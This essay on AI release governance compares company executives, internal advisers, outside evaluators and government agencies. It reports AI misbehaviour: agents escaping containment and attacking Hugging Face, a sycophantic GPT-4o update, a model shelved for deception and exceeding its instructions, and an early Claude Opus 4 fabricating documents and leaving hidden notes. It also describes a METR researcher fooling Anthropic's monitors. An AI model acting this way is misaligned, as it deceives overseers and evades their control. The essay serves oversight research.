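Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for making sure the policy works, decide together whether to proceed with a model. Before proceeding, they send their decision, the capability report and any expert feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the board. The Trust doesn't vote on individual releases, but if a chief executive repeatedly ignored its concerns, it could eventually choose directors who are less supportive of that executive. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

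Requiring two people to agree is a stronger check than advice that one person can reject, but how much stronger depends on who the second person is. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so both decision makers had helped build the company and stood to gain from its success.

Outsiders can check Anthropic's reasoning in the risk reports it has promised since the February 2026 revision, but a critic who finds a serious mistake still has to persuade the company to act on it.

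Executives can also use their discretion to be more cautious than a policy requires. In his November 30 statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei delayed Anthropic's next training run and announced that the company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He can presumably end that pause on similar authority.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, staff prepare a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan. General release can follow only after such a body judges the safety case adequate. On paper, this gives these bodies something close to a veto. But the council's leader, Shane Legg, co-founded the company, and it is unclear whether the company's scheming safety case affected the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

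Microsoft asks the most of its advisers. Their deployment recommendation to executives must argue, among other things, that a model's benefits outweigh its residual risk. Microsoft staff therefore have to take a position on the whole decision, while OpenAI's advisory group can limit itself to assessing the risk.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

Formal release decisions come late, after staff have already made other choices about risk. Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's own disclosures to describe several such choices in the weeks before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. On June 27, 2026, responders connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on July 7, and the agents later found a new route to the internet and attacked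 Hugging Face. It is not public whether the board committee knew about the earlier containment failures.

OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safety measures divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

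During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. A model trains without internet access, and if monitors detect that it has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI made the decision for this one event in advance, so no one has to weigh the evidence when it happens.

Other halts depend on people. On September 20, an agent in training found a flaw in its environment's network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would shorten only the time between the order and the halt, because someone still has to be sure enough to give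 the order. In June, responders had looked at suspicious activity and decided not to order a halt.

OpenAI's review before internal deployment includes tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of earlier work by OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, to see how the new model would behave. Once staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI monitors all of this use.

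A model can pass that review and still fail in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Internal use served as another test and gave the company realistic evidence before any customer was involved. But it also meant letting an imperfectly understood model work on real systems, and because the company's network connects to others, a failure could affect people outside the company.

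Before external deployment, staff run more safety evaluations, attack the model with automated tools, and re-examine the warnings monitors raised during internal use. Outsiders also test the most capable models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any stage. This optional review is weaker than the Preparedness Framework, under which the group reviews every covered deployment, but the stages include many smaller decisions that would never have reached a committee of senior leaders.

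The group has more authority after OpenAI's safeguards fail. Any employee can propose that the company publish the incident, and if staff disagree about publishing it, the group decides.

### What OpenAI's safety cases must contain

OpenAI wants safety documentation before training continues. Its initial guidelines for that documentation cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. For Larch, the documentation could include evidence that the model can't escape its test environment, a record of who is on duty to stop a run, and an explanation of why an earlier model reached the internet and what engineers changed afterwards.

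The requirement to investigate incidents is particularly useful. A company can describe its containment convincingly even when its own logs record that a model got out last month. Staff could easily put off reviewing a problem that seemed minor at first, but they can't if they have to explain each failure before training continues.

To make a safety case from these contents, Larch's developer would need to state how much risk it accepts and connect each piece of evidence to that level. Otherwise, it could describe every safeguard accurately and still not show that together they reduce the risk enough.

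Who checks a safety case also matters, because the team that wrote it wants to continue training and already considers some objections answered. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies develop processes for both producing and reviewing safety cases. A reviewer with the authority to send a safety case back would be more useful than one who can only add comments, especially if the next training run is already scheduled.

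### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI described its decision to launch a model update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before deployment. OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was the wrong call.

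The company's account leaves out who approved the launch, how many testers were uneasy, and whether any of them advised against going ahead. The Preparedness Framework would have been little help, because it covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement risks, not sycophancy.

The testers had noticed something real but couldn't say what harm it would do, so they couldn't estimate the probability of harm. They could still have recommended waiting a week to find out what was wrong. Suppose a bad launch would be 20 times as harmful as a week's delay, and the extra week would reveal any fault. Then waiting is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the testers' unease points to a serious problem. An evaluator allowed to report only measured results or well-supported probabilities would have to leave that unease out.

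The case is weaker evidence for heeding testers than it appears. People remember the warning because the launch went badly. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates and nearly all of those updates turn out fine, an executive can learn very little from their unease. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers object or how often they are right.

OpenAI changed its process and promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good.

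### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

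OpenAI had been testing for the second problem. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. A successor that got worse at this would therefore have been noticeable in a way that sycophancy could not be in 2025.

The public knows much less about how the company made this decision. OpenAI's brief explanation didn't include the test scores, the "bar" that the model failed to meet, or a probability of harm. The public also doesn't know whether the testers recommended cancellation or only reported their findings, what the Safety Advisory Group advised, whether the board committee intervened, or which executive made the final choice.

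In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several scientists welcomed the cancellation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the available information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and that outsiders need a way to find out how companies make them.

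OpenAI's decision to drop a model weeks before its launch shows that commercial pressure doesn't always determine what a company releases. However, OpenAI may have given up little, because its best product, GPT-6 Astra, was already on sale and the dropped model would only have improved on it. Canceling the original Astra after months of preparation would have been harder.

In 2025 the measurements supported releasing OpenAI's model, but the testers' impressions didn't. In 2026, as far as outsiders can tell, the measurements may themselves have supported cancellation. The two cases therefore don't establish that OpenAI ignored its testers in 2025 and had learned to listen to them by 2026. It would be much better evidence that the company now takes testers' judgment seriously if it held back a model that they objected to even though every score looked good.

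### Should executives have the last word?

Executives can see more of what is at stake than evaluators can. Larch's testers know how Larch breaks into networks, but the chief executive also hears from hospitals that want to use it for defence and knows what rivals are about to release. The chief executive controls the budget too, and can pay for another month of tests or a larger monitoring team instead of rejecting the model. Advisers may also lean towards caution, because people will blame them for a disaster they failed to predict but will rarely notice a benefit they delayed.

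Accountability is another reason to have one named person accept the risk, because that person can't later blame a committee. A board can dismiss a chief executive who made a reckless decision, and a court may be able to hold the company liable. Evaluators usually have less to lose, so if they made the decision, the people with the power to accept a risk might not be the ones held responsible for it.

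The strength of this argument depends on how well the people who decide can be held accountable. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems spoke publicly, but the public never learned who had made the decision. Accountability after the event also works badly for the largest harms. A company can't compensate the victims of an epidemic, and dismissing its chief executive wouldn't help them. The company therefore has less reason to avoid such harms than the people who would suffer them do.

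The conflict of interest can affect decisions even when everyone is honest. Suppose the risk could reasonably be estimated at 0.1% or 0.4%, and the company's limit is 0.25%. An executive with customers waiting will find the arguments for 0.1% a little more convincing, and may do so again with the next model. Over time, the company's decisions can lean towards release even if each one is defensible.

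Even an executive with good judgment can make things worse by overruling advice. Suppose a company proposes 100 releases, of which 10 are too dangerous. Its advisers object to 8 of those 10 and to 9 of the 90 that are fine. The chief executive overrules 8 of the 17 objections and is right to do so in 6 cases. The other 2 raise the number of dangerous releases that go ahead from 2 to 4.

| | Dangerous models released | Acceptable models held back |
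|---|---|---|
| Chief executive always follows the advice | 2 | 9 |
| Chief executive overrules 8 objections | 4 | 3 |

The chief executive was right three times out of four when overruling advisers. This spared six good models from delay but released two additional dangerous ones, which was worthwhile only if a dangerous release is less than three times as bad as a needless delay. If it is 100 times as bad, the chief executive has to be right more than 99% of the time. Executives' wider knowledge is therefore a good reason to let them overrule advice on modest risks, but for potential catastrophes they would need to be extraordinarily good at telling false alarms from real ones.

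An outsider could begin to check this if companies published how often executives reject their advisers' recommendations and what happened afterwards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, and its employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. But the company has not committed to publishing that recommendation.

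## What outside evaluators conclude and whether they advise on release

Anthropic once published an outside evaluator's warning against deploying one of its models. Such advice is rare, partly because companies usually ask outsiders for something narrower. OpenAI, for example, has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. It describes them as open-ended work in which a team uses its own methods to reach "a claim or assessment" about a particular capability. For GPT-5, the capabilities included working alone for long periods, deceiving overseers, planning laboratory work and hacking, all of which an evaluator can assess without discussing release.

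Besides advice, outside evaluators have published verbal judgments of risk, test findings that do not certify a model, and checks of a company's safety claims.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic summarised the results in its May 2025 system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. When deception would help the model reach a goal, it deceived people at high rates. In some runs it fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

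On May 22, Anthropic released a later version of Claude Opus 4 than the one Apollo had tested. Anthropic explained in the system card that the early version was too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Its own tests had found the same weakness, and it was confident that later training had largely fixed it. Anthropic also objected that Apollo's scenarios were extreme and had told the model to pursue a goal at all costs. The release's stronger protections did not address Apollo's concern, because they were mainly meant to prevent theft of the model and to stop it from helping with weapons of mass destruction.

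It isn't clear how much difference Apollo's advice made, because Anthropic already knew about the weakness and might have fixed it anyway. But because the advice was public, Anthropic had to explain why it went ahead. If Apollo had supplied only a table of deception rates, Anthropic could have published it and left readers to guess whether the rates were alarming.

Apollo's advice also depended on an unstated limit on how much deception was tolerable, and Apollo did not estimate the chance that the model would harm anyone. Other evaluators might not have drawn the same conclusion from tests in artificial scenarios. When METR assessed the risk from companies' AI agents a year later, it put little weight on synthetic demonstrations of misbehaviour, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). An executive who hears only "do not deploy" won't learn that experts disagree about how much such evidence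 shows.

### METR's judgment on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, gives neither a probability of harm nor advice on release. It examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. The companies also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored agents.

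METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgment. On motive, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

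The evidence on opportunity came partly from a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors can read a model's reasoning, and they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes in the same way. METR therefore expected current models to have great difficulty evading the monitors as the researcher did.

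METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The word "plausibly" has no defined range, unlike the IPCC's "very likely". One executive could take it to mean 5% and another 50%, and nobody could later score METR's accuracy. METR's statement about what agents could not do is more useful, because a company that can still find and stop a large rogue deployment has a second defence if its monitors miss the start of one.

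METR also warned that this reassurance would not last, because it expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. About two months after the report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company took a week to find out. The incident doesn't quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, since staff had started the agents for a test, but it supports METR's finding that monitoring was uneven in quality.

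Advice on release would have been an odd fit for this report, because METR assessed companies rather than individual models and wants to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for launches. The companies still had to decide whether to keep using these agents under the existing monitors. METR could have said whether this was acceptable for now, but it didn't. An executive who wants to continue using the agents and one who wants tighter restrictions can both find support in the report.

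### The UK institute's findings

The UK's AI Security Institute does not declare models safe. When the British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* stated that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe and that the institute would not be responsible for developers' release decisions.

One of its research projects shows why a clean test result would not justify a certificate. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether the models sabotaged safety research. The researchers also measured how well the models could tell a test from real use. A model that behaves well throughout may be trustworthy, or it may have recognised the simulation. Even a model that would never sabotage research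 might help a criminal write malware.

AISI can still test a company's conclusions about its own model. On December 1, 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI wrote that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity.

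AISI went further than reporting a score by comparing the evidence with a threshold. But OpenAI had chosen the threshold, so AISI did not have to decide how much danger was too much. AISI also left open whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, which these tests could not have established because AISI ran them with the safeguards off. Nobody was defending the network either, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results are therefore much better evidence of what the models can do than of the risk from the product that customers use.

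The report came almost three months after GPT-6 Astra became available, too late to inform its release. But it gave outsiders a reason, independent of OpenAI's own tests, to believe the rating. The same method would be more valuable if a company had rated a dangerous model too low.

### Testing a company's own claims

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) proposes building the whole assessment around such claims, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify what developers say about safety. Developers would have to make claims specific enough to be proven wrong.

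Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists the claims that a developer should be able to make. Apollo is testing four of them in a pilot at OpenAI. These four concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that its developers use to align or control it or its successors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the versions that OpenAI announced for the pilot.

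| Subject | What a developer should be able to claim | What Apollo is testing at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It did not incentivise subversion | It did not incentivise subversion |
| Tests | Strong tests suggest the model has no propensity for subversion | Strong tests do not elicit subversion |
| Internal use | No model ever attempted subversion | Models have not attempted subversion |
| Reasoning | Subversive reasoning would be detected | Subversive reasoning would be detectable |

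The pilot's claim about tests is easier to check, because it describes what happened when people tried to provoke the model. Concluding that the model lacks the propensity requires an inference from those tests, which could be wrong if the model recognised them. The change from "detected" to "detectable" also weakens the claim. A plan to disable a monitor could be detectable by an expert reading the model's reasoning but go undetected if the company's systems never check that reasoning.

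These claims are easier to disprove than to prove. One confirmed attempt during internal use would disprove the claim that there had been none. If Apollo instead reads 3,000 randomly chosen records and finds no attempts, the rule of three lets it be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all records contain one, assuming it would recognise an attempt when it saw it. If staff have used the models a million times, there could still have been about 1,000 attempts.

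An evaluator that only checks claims would still come close to making a recommendation if the result were bad. Apollo writes that developers must be able to make the four claims confidently "in order to safely continue developing frontier AI", so if it falsified one, anyone who knew this position could infer what Apollo thought OpenAI should do. A good result would not imply the opposite advice, because a model that never subverts its developers can still be dangerous if criminals use it.

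### The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model comes too late and doesn't show how well a company's monitors work or how its staff respond to warnings. Such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

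METR had already done two short assessments inside companies. After its three weeks at Anthropic, it spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. GovAI reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

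In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its pilots with four organisations on November 16.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI said it would give them access to selected models, including unreleased ones, as well as versions saved at different points in training, training data, monitoring records and researchers. Apollo plans one report on whether training encouraged subversion and another on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts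 affect its conclusions.

The rule on employees' statements is stricter. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that nobody reads the monitors' alerts at weekends. The engineer may be wrong, so it is reasonable to ask OpenAI for confirmation. But if OpenAI refuses and the records are unclear, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, and they may never find out that it was about unread alerts.

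In a six-week pilot starting in early December, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted). According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and to selected tests, safety case documents and many transcripts. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff, and OpenAI must approve each person who works on site.

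Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The published report could therefore omit the worst behaviour Transluce finds.

Disputes over access or redaction go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then to executives and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee, and it will give the committee its full, unredacted findings. This last term may be the most important in the agreement, because the committee's part-time members will get a report that management hasn't edited.

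METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It plans to publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also points to a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will learn less from this arrangement about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

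### The dispute over employee-level access

Several researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved, it must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation.

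OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

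In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo could say little about three of its four claims, and its conclusion about training would cover only part of the process.

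The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised. Transluce, which agreed to the terms and welcomes the pilot, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but standards were just as lacking in September, when Altman made the promise. Mowshowitz reaches a similar view, though he is glad the pilots are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

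GovAI recommends that companies go further by giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and anything else they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. Assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. GovAI acknowledges that this would expose more trade secrets and take up staff time. It suggests supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they work for a competitor.

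Access also determines which conclusions an evaluator can support. An evaluator who has six weeks with selected tests may be able to find out whether those tests catch deception, but would not learn enough to advise on releasing a model. The release decision also depends on the model's hacking abilities, its safeguards and what customers would gain from it.

### Should an outside evaluator advise on release?

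The case for advice is strongest when the decision maker has little time or technical knowledge. A part-time board member may not know how to interpret a 60-page report on monitoring failures, but will understand "do not give this model to staff until the monitors cover every agent". The evaluators also know which tests they didn't have time to run and which results they distrust. They may also have noticed that staff were slow to respond to alerts, which is hard to include in a probability but could justify a delay.

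Advice on release is also harder to ignore than findings alone. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A company can thank an evaluator for "valuable findings" and change nothing. But if the evaluator has publicly advised against release, the company has to act on the advice or defend its refusal, as Anthropic did.

An evaluator that advises against release may lose access to later models. Suppose Larch's developer will build four more models, each with a serious flaw that an outside evaluator would find. If the evaluator only reports its findings, the company fixes 40% of the flaws and always invites it back, for an expected 1.6 fixes. If the evaluator also advises against each release, the company fixes 70% of the flaws the evaluator reports. But if the company drops the evaluator after the first warning, the expected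 number of fixes is only 0.7. Advising against release leads to more fixes only if the evaluator has more than about a 63% chance of being invited back after each warning.

With a contract that guarantees access to all four models, the expected number would be 2.8. The risk of losing access is therefore a good reason for caution under voluntary arrangements, but it is also a reason to negotiate longer contracts. There is some evidence that evaluators can still get work after giving advice. Eighteen months after Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 became public, OpenAI invited Apollo in, although the warning was about a competitor's model.

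An evaluator that gives no advice on release can still face pressure. METR gave no such advice in its report on the four companies, yet it acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design and smaller judgments. Until a company had approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling the public. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and, without telling readers, dropped some details that supported its main claims. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

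METR stands by its conclusions, and it had more independence than in some earlier projects because the companies could not veto the public report. But it showed restraint because it needed the companies' cooperation, and any evaluator who depends on a company for access has the same problem. A recommendation makes the problem worse because it threatens a launch as well as a reputation. Evaluators also rely on helpful staff. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* they fear that this will discourage others from working closely with outsiders.

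Pressure on evaluators also makes their silence less reassuring. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and an independent evaluator warns against 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. If the evaluator doesn't warn against a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to 2.4%. If pressure suppresses half of all the evaluator's warnings, that chance is 6.6%, but a reader who doesn't know about the pressure will still think it is 2.4%.

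A favourable recommendation poses a different danger because the company can use it to deflect criticism. An executive could announce that "independent experts supported the release" when they had examined only one part of one model's training. A company might also consult several evaluators and publish the opinion it liked best. If each of three evaluators independently has an 80% chance of advising against a dangerous model, there is a 49% chance that at least one will fail to advise against it.

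Evaluators have some protection against this. Under its published rules, Apollo Research refuses work that would misrepresent its results and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of evaluations of that company. It went ahead with the OpenAI pilot, but said publicly that OpenAI's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Because Apollo has disclosed how little it may be able to see, OpenAI will find it harder to present the results as proof that nothing is wrong.

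Advice against release is also easier to justify than advice in favour. Apollo can conclude that Larch's scheming alone makes it too dangerous without knowing about its ransomware risk, but to recommend release, Apollo would have to know that every other serious risk was acceptable too. A specialist who advises against release still assumes that the benefits don't outweigh the danger, and should state that assumption.

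An evaluator can also state a warning in terms of the company's own limit. Larch's evaluators could write, "Unrestricted release carries a 12% chance of major ransomware losses, four times the limit you set." This is almost as hard to ignore as "do not release", and the company can't dismiss it as the evaluators' personal caution. AISI did something similar when it compared its results with OpenAI's Critical threshold. The method works only if the company has published a limit precise enough to compare results against.

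Evaluators can also recommend fixes instead of a release decision. A recommendation such as "extend monitoring to every internal agent" draws on what they know best and doesn't require them to weigh the model's benefits. GovAI proposes that the company name a senior employee to be accountable for its response, publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, and report on its progress. If the company released the model before finishing the fixes, outsiders could at least see which advice it hadn't followed.

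## When a government agency makes the decision

A company can reject an outside evaluator's advice, but it can't legally ignore an agency with the power to block a release. The main reason to give an agency that power is that it can count everyone's losses, while a company may count only the costs it expects to pay. The agency also answers to elected politicians, and through them to the public.

Someone still has to estimate the risk for the agency. Governments have argued for decades about whether the people who estimate risk should work separately from the people who decide whether to accept it.

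### Risk assessment in US agencies

By 1980, critics were challenging US agencies' decisions on saccharin, formaldehyde, asbestos and other substances. Congress asked for a study of whether to take scientific assessment away from the regulators. The National Research Council published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, often called the Red Book. The Red Book distinguished risk assessment (estimating what harm a substance does and how certain the estimate is) from risk management (comparing possible responses and choosing one). It said agencies should distinguish clearly between the two, but advised against moving them into separate organisations.

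A bill from Representative William Wampler would have created a council of 15 full-time scientists to settle disputed scientific questions within 90 days. Agencies would have had to accept the council's answers. An industry group proposed a part-time panel whose findings would be advisory.

The National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's report, explains why the committee disagreed. Its most fundamental objection was that moving the assessors would not remove value judgments from their work. When data run out, an assessor has to choose how cautious to be. Scientists made such a choice when they assumed either that dioxin was harmless below a certain dose or that it wasn't. A separate body would make the same choices, and it "would then have to become politically accountable" for them. The committee preferred written guidelines that settle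 such choices the same way for every substance.

The committee also thought that assessors and regulators need to talk to each other, because a regulator who thinks of a new option halfway through needs a new estimate and may misread the old one without help. It had seen delays and mismatched priorities when one institute assessed workplace hazards for a separate regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA had also tried having one office assess carcinogens and another draft the rules, but it had so few staff that the same people ended up doing both.

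The committee compared several agencies and found no structure that reliably produced better assessments. This is weak evidence against separation, because the committee acknowledged having little data and relying heavily on its members' experience. It was more confident about independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency's pesticide office had to submit its proposals to a panel of outside scientists, and the National Academies found that the office's final assessments were generally of high quality and that both the public and the industry accepted them.

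A shared assessment can also serve several decision makers. One panel assessed formaldehyde for four agencies, and the scientific community accepted its work. The agencies did not all take the same action. The committee considered this reasonable because the agencies had different duties, like Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian.

The National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, the 1996 successor to the Red Book, objected more strongly to a strict separation. Its committee argued that describing a risk for a decision maker involves "complex, value-laden judgments", and that experts need to discuss these with the people the decision will affect. People start making these judgments when they define the problem. The committee also said that, even with better data, an assessment that addresses only one perspective will be inadequate for people with a very different one.

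Larch's evaluators, for example, estimated the chance of at least $1 billion in ransomware losses. Hospital patients might care more about deaths, and small firms about many attacks that each bankrupt one business. If the evaluators hear from these people only after finishing their report, they will have estimated the wrong harm. *Understanding Risk* quotes a review of polluted nuclear weapons sites that called for the public to help define the scope of the assessment from the start. Consulting the public takes time, and an AI company weeks from a launch will have little to spare, so the consultation would have to begin while the model was still in training.

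### Food safety in Europe

The European Union chose the separation that the 1983 committee had advised against. After the mad cow disease crisis, it passed a law in 2002 creating the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), whose experts assess risks and publish their opinions. The European Commission and the member states decide what to allow, and they may also consider economic, ethical and practical factors.

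In July 2023, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reported no critical areas of concern about the weedkiller glyphosate, but listed several gaps in the data. EU member states voted twice that autumn on renewing its approval, and neither vote produced the required majority for or against. The European Commission then had to decide, and it renewed the approval for ten years. A government could oppose renewal because the gaps worried it more than they worried the Commission, without disputing EFSA's toxicology.

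EFSA sometimes gives something close to a verdict. In 2021 it concluded that titanium dioxide, a white colouring, was no longer safe as a food additive because EFSA could not rule out damage to DNA. This reasoning puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the additive. That burden comes from EU law, which allows an additive only if the evidence shows no safety concern at the proposed level of use, so EFSA did not have to choose it. The EU banned titanium dioxide in food in 2022, while Britain continued to allow it.

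### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both assesses drugs and decides whether to approve them. Its staff review a company's trials, and for some drugs it also asks a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence and vote. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* explains that these votes are only advice and that FDA leadership makes the final decision. The committees are the best-documented example of evaluators whose recommendations a decision maker can reject.

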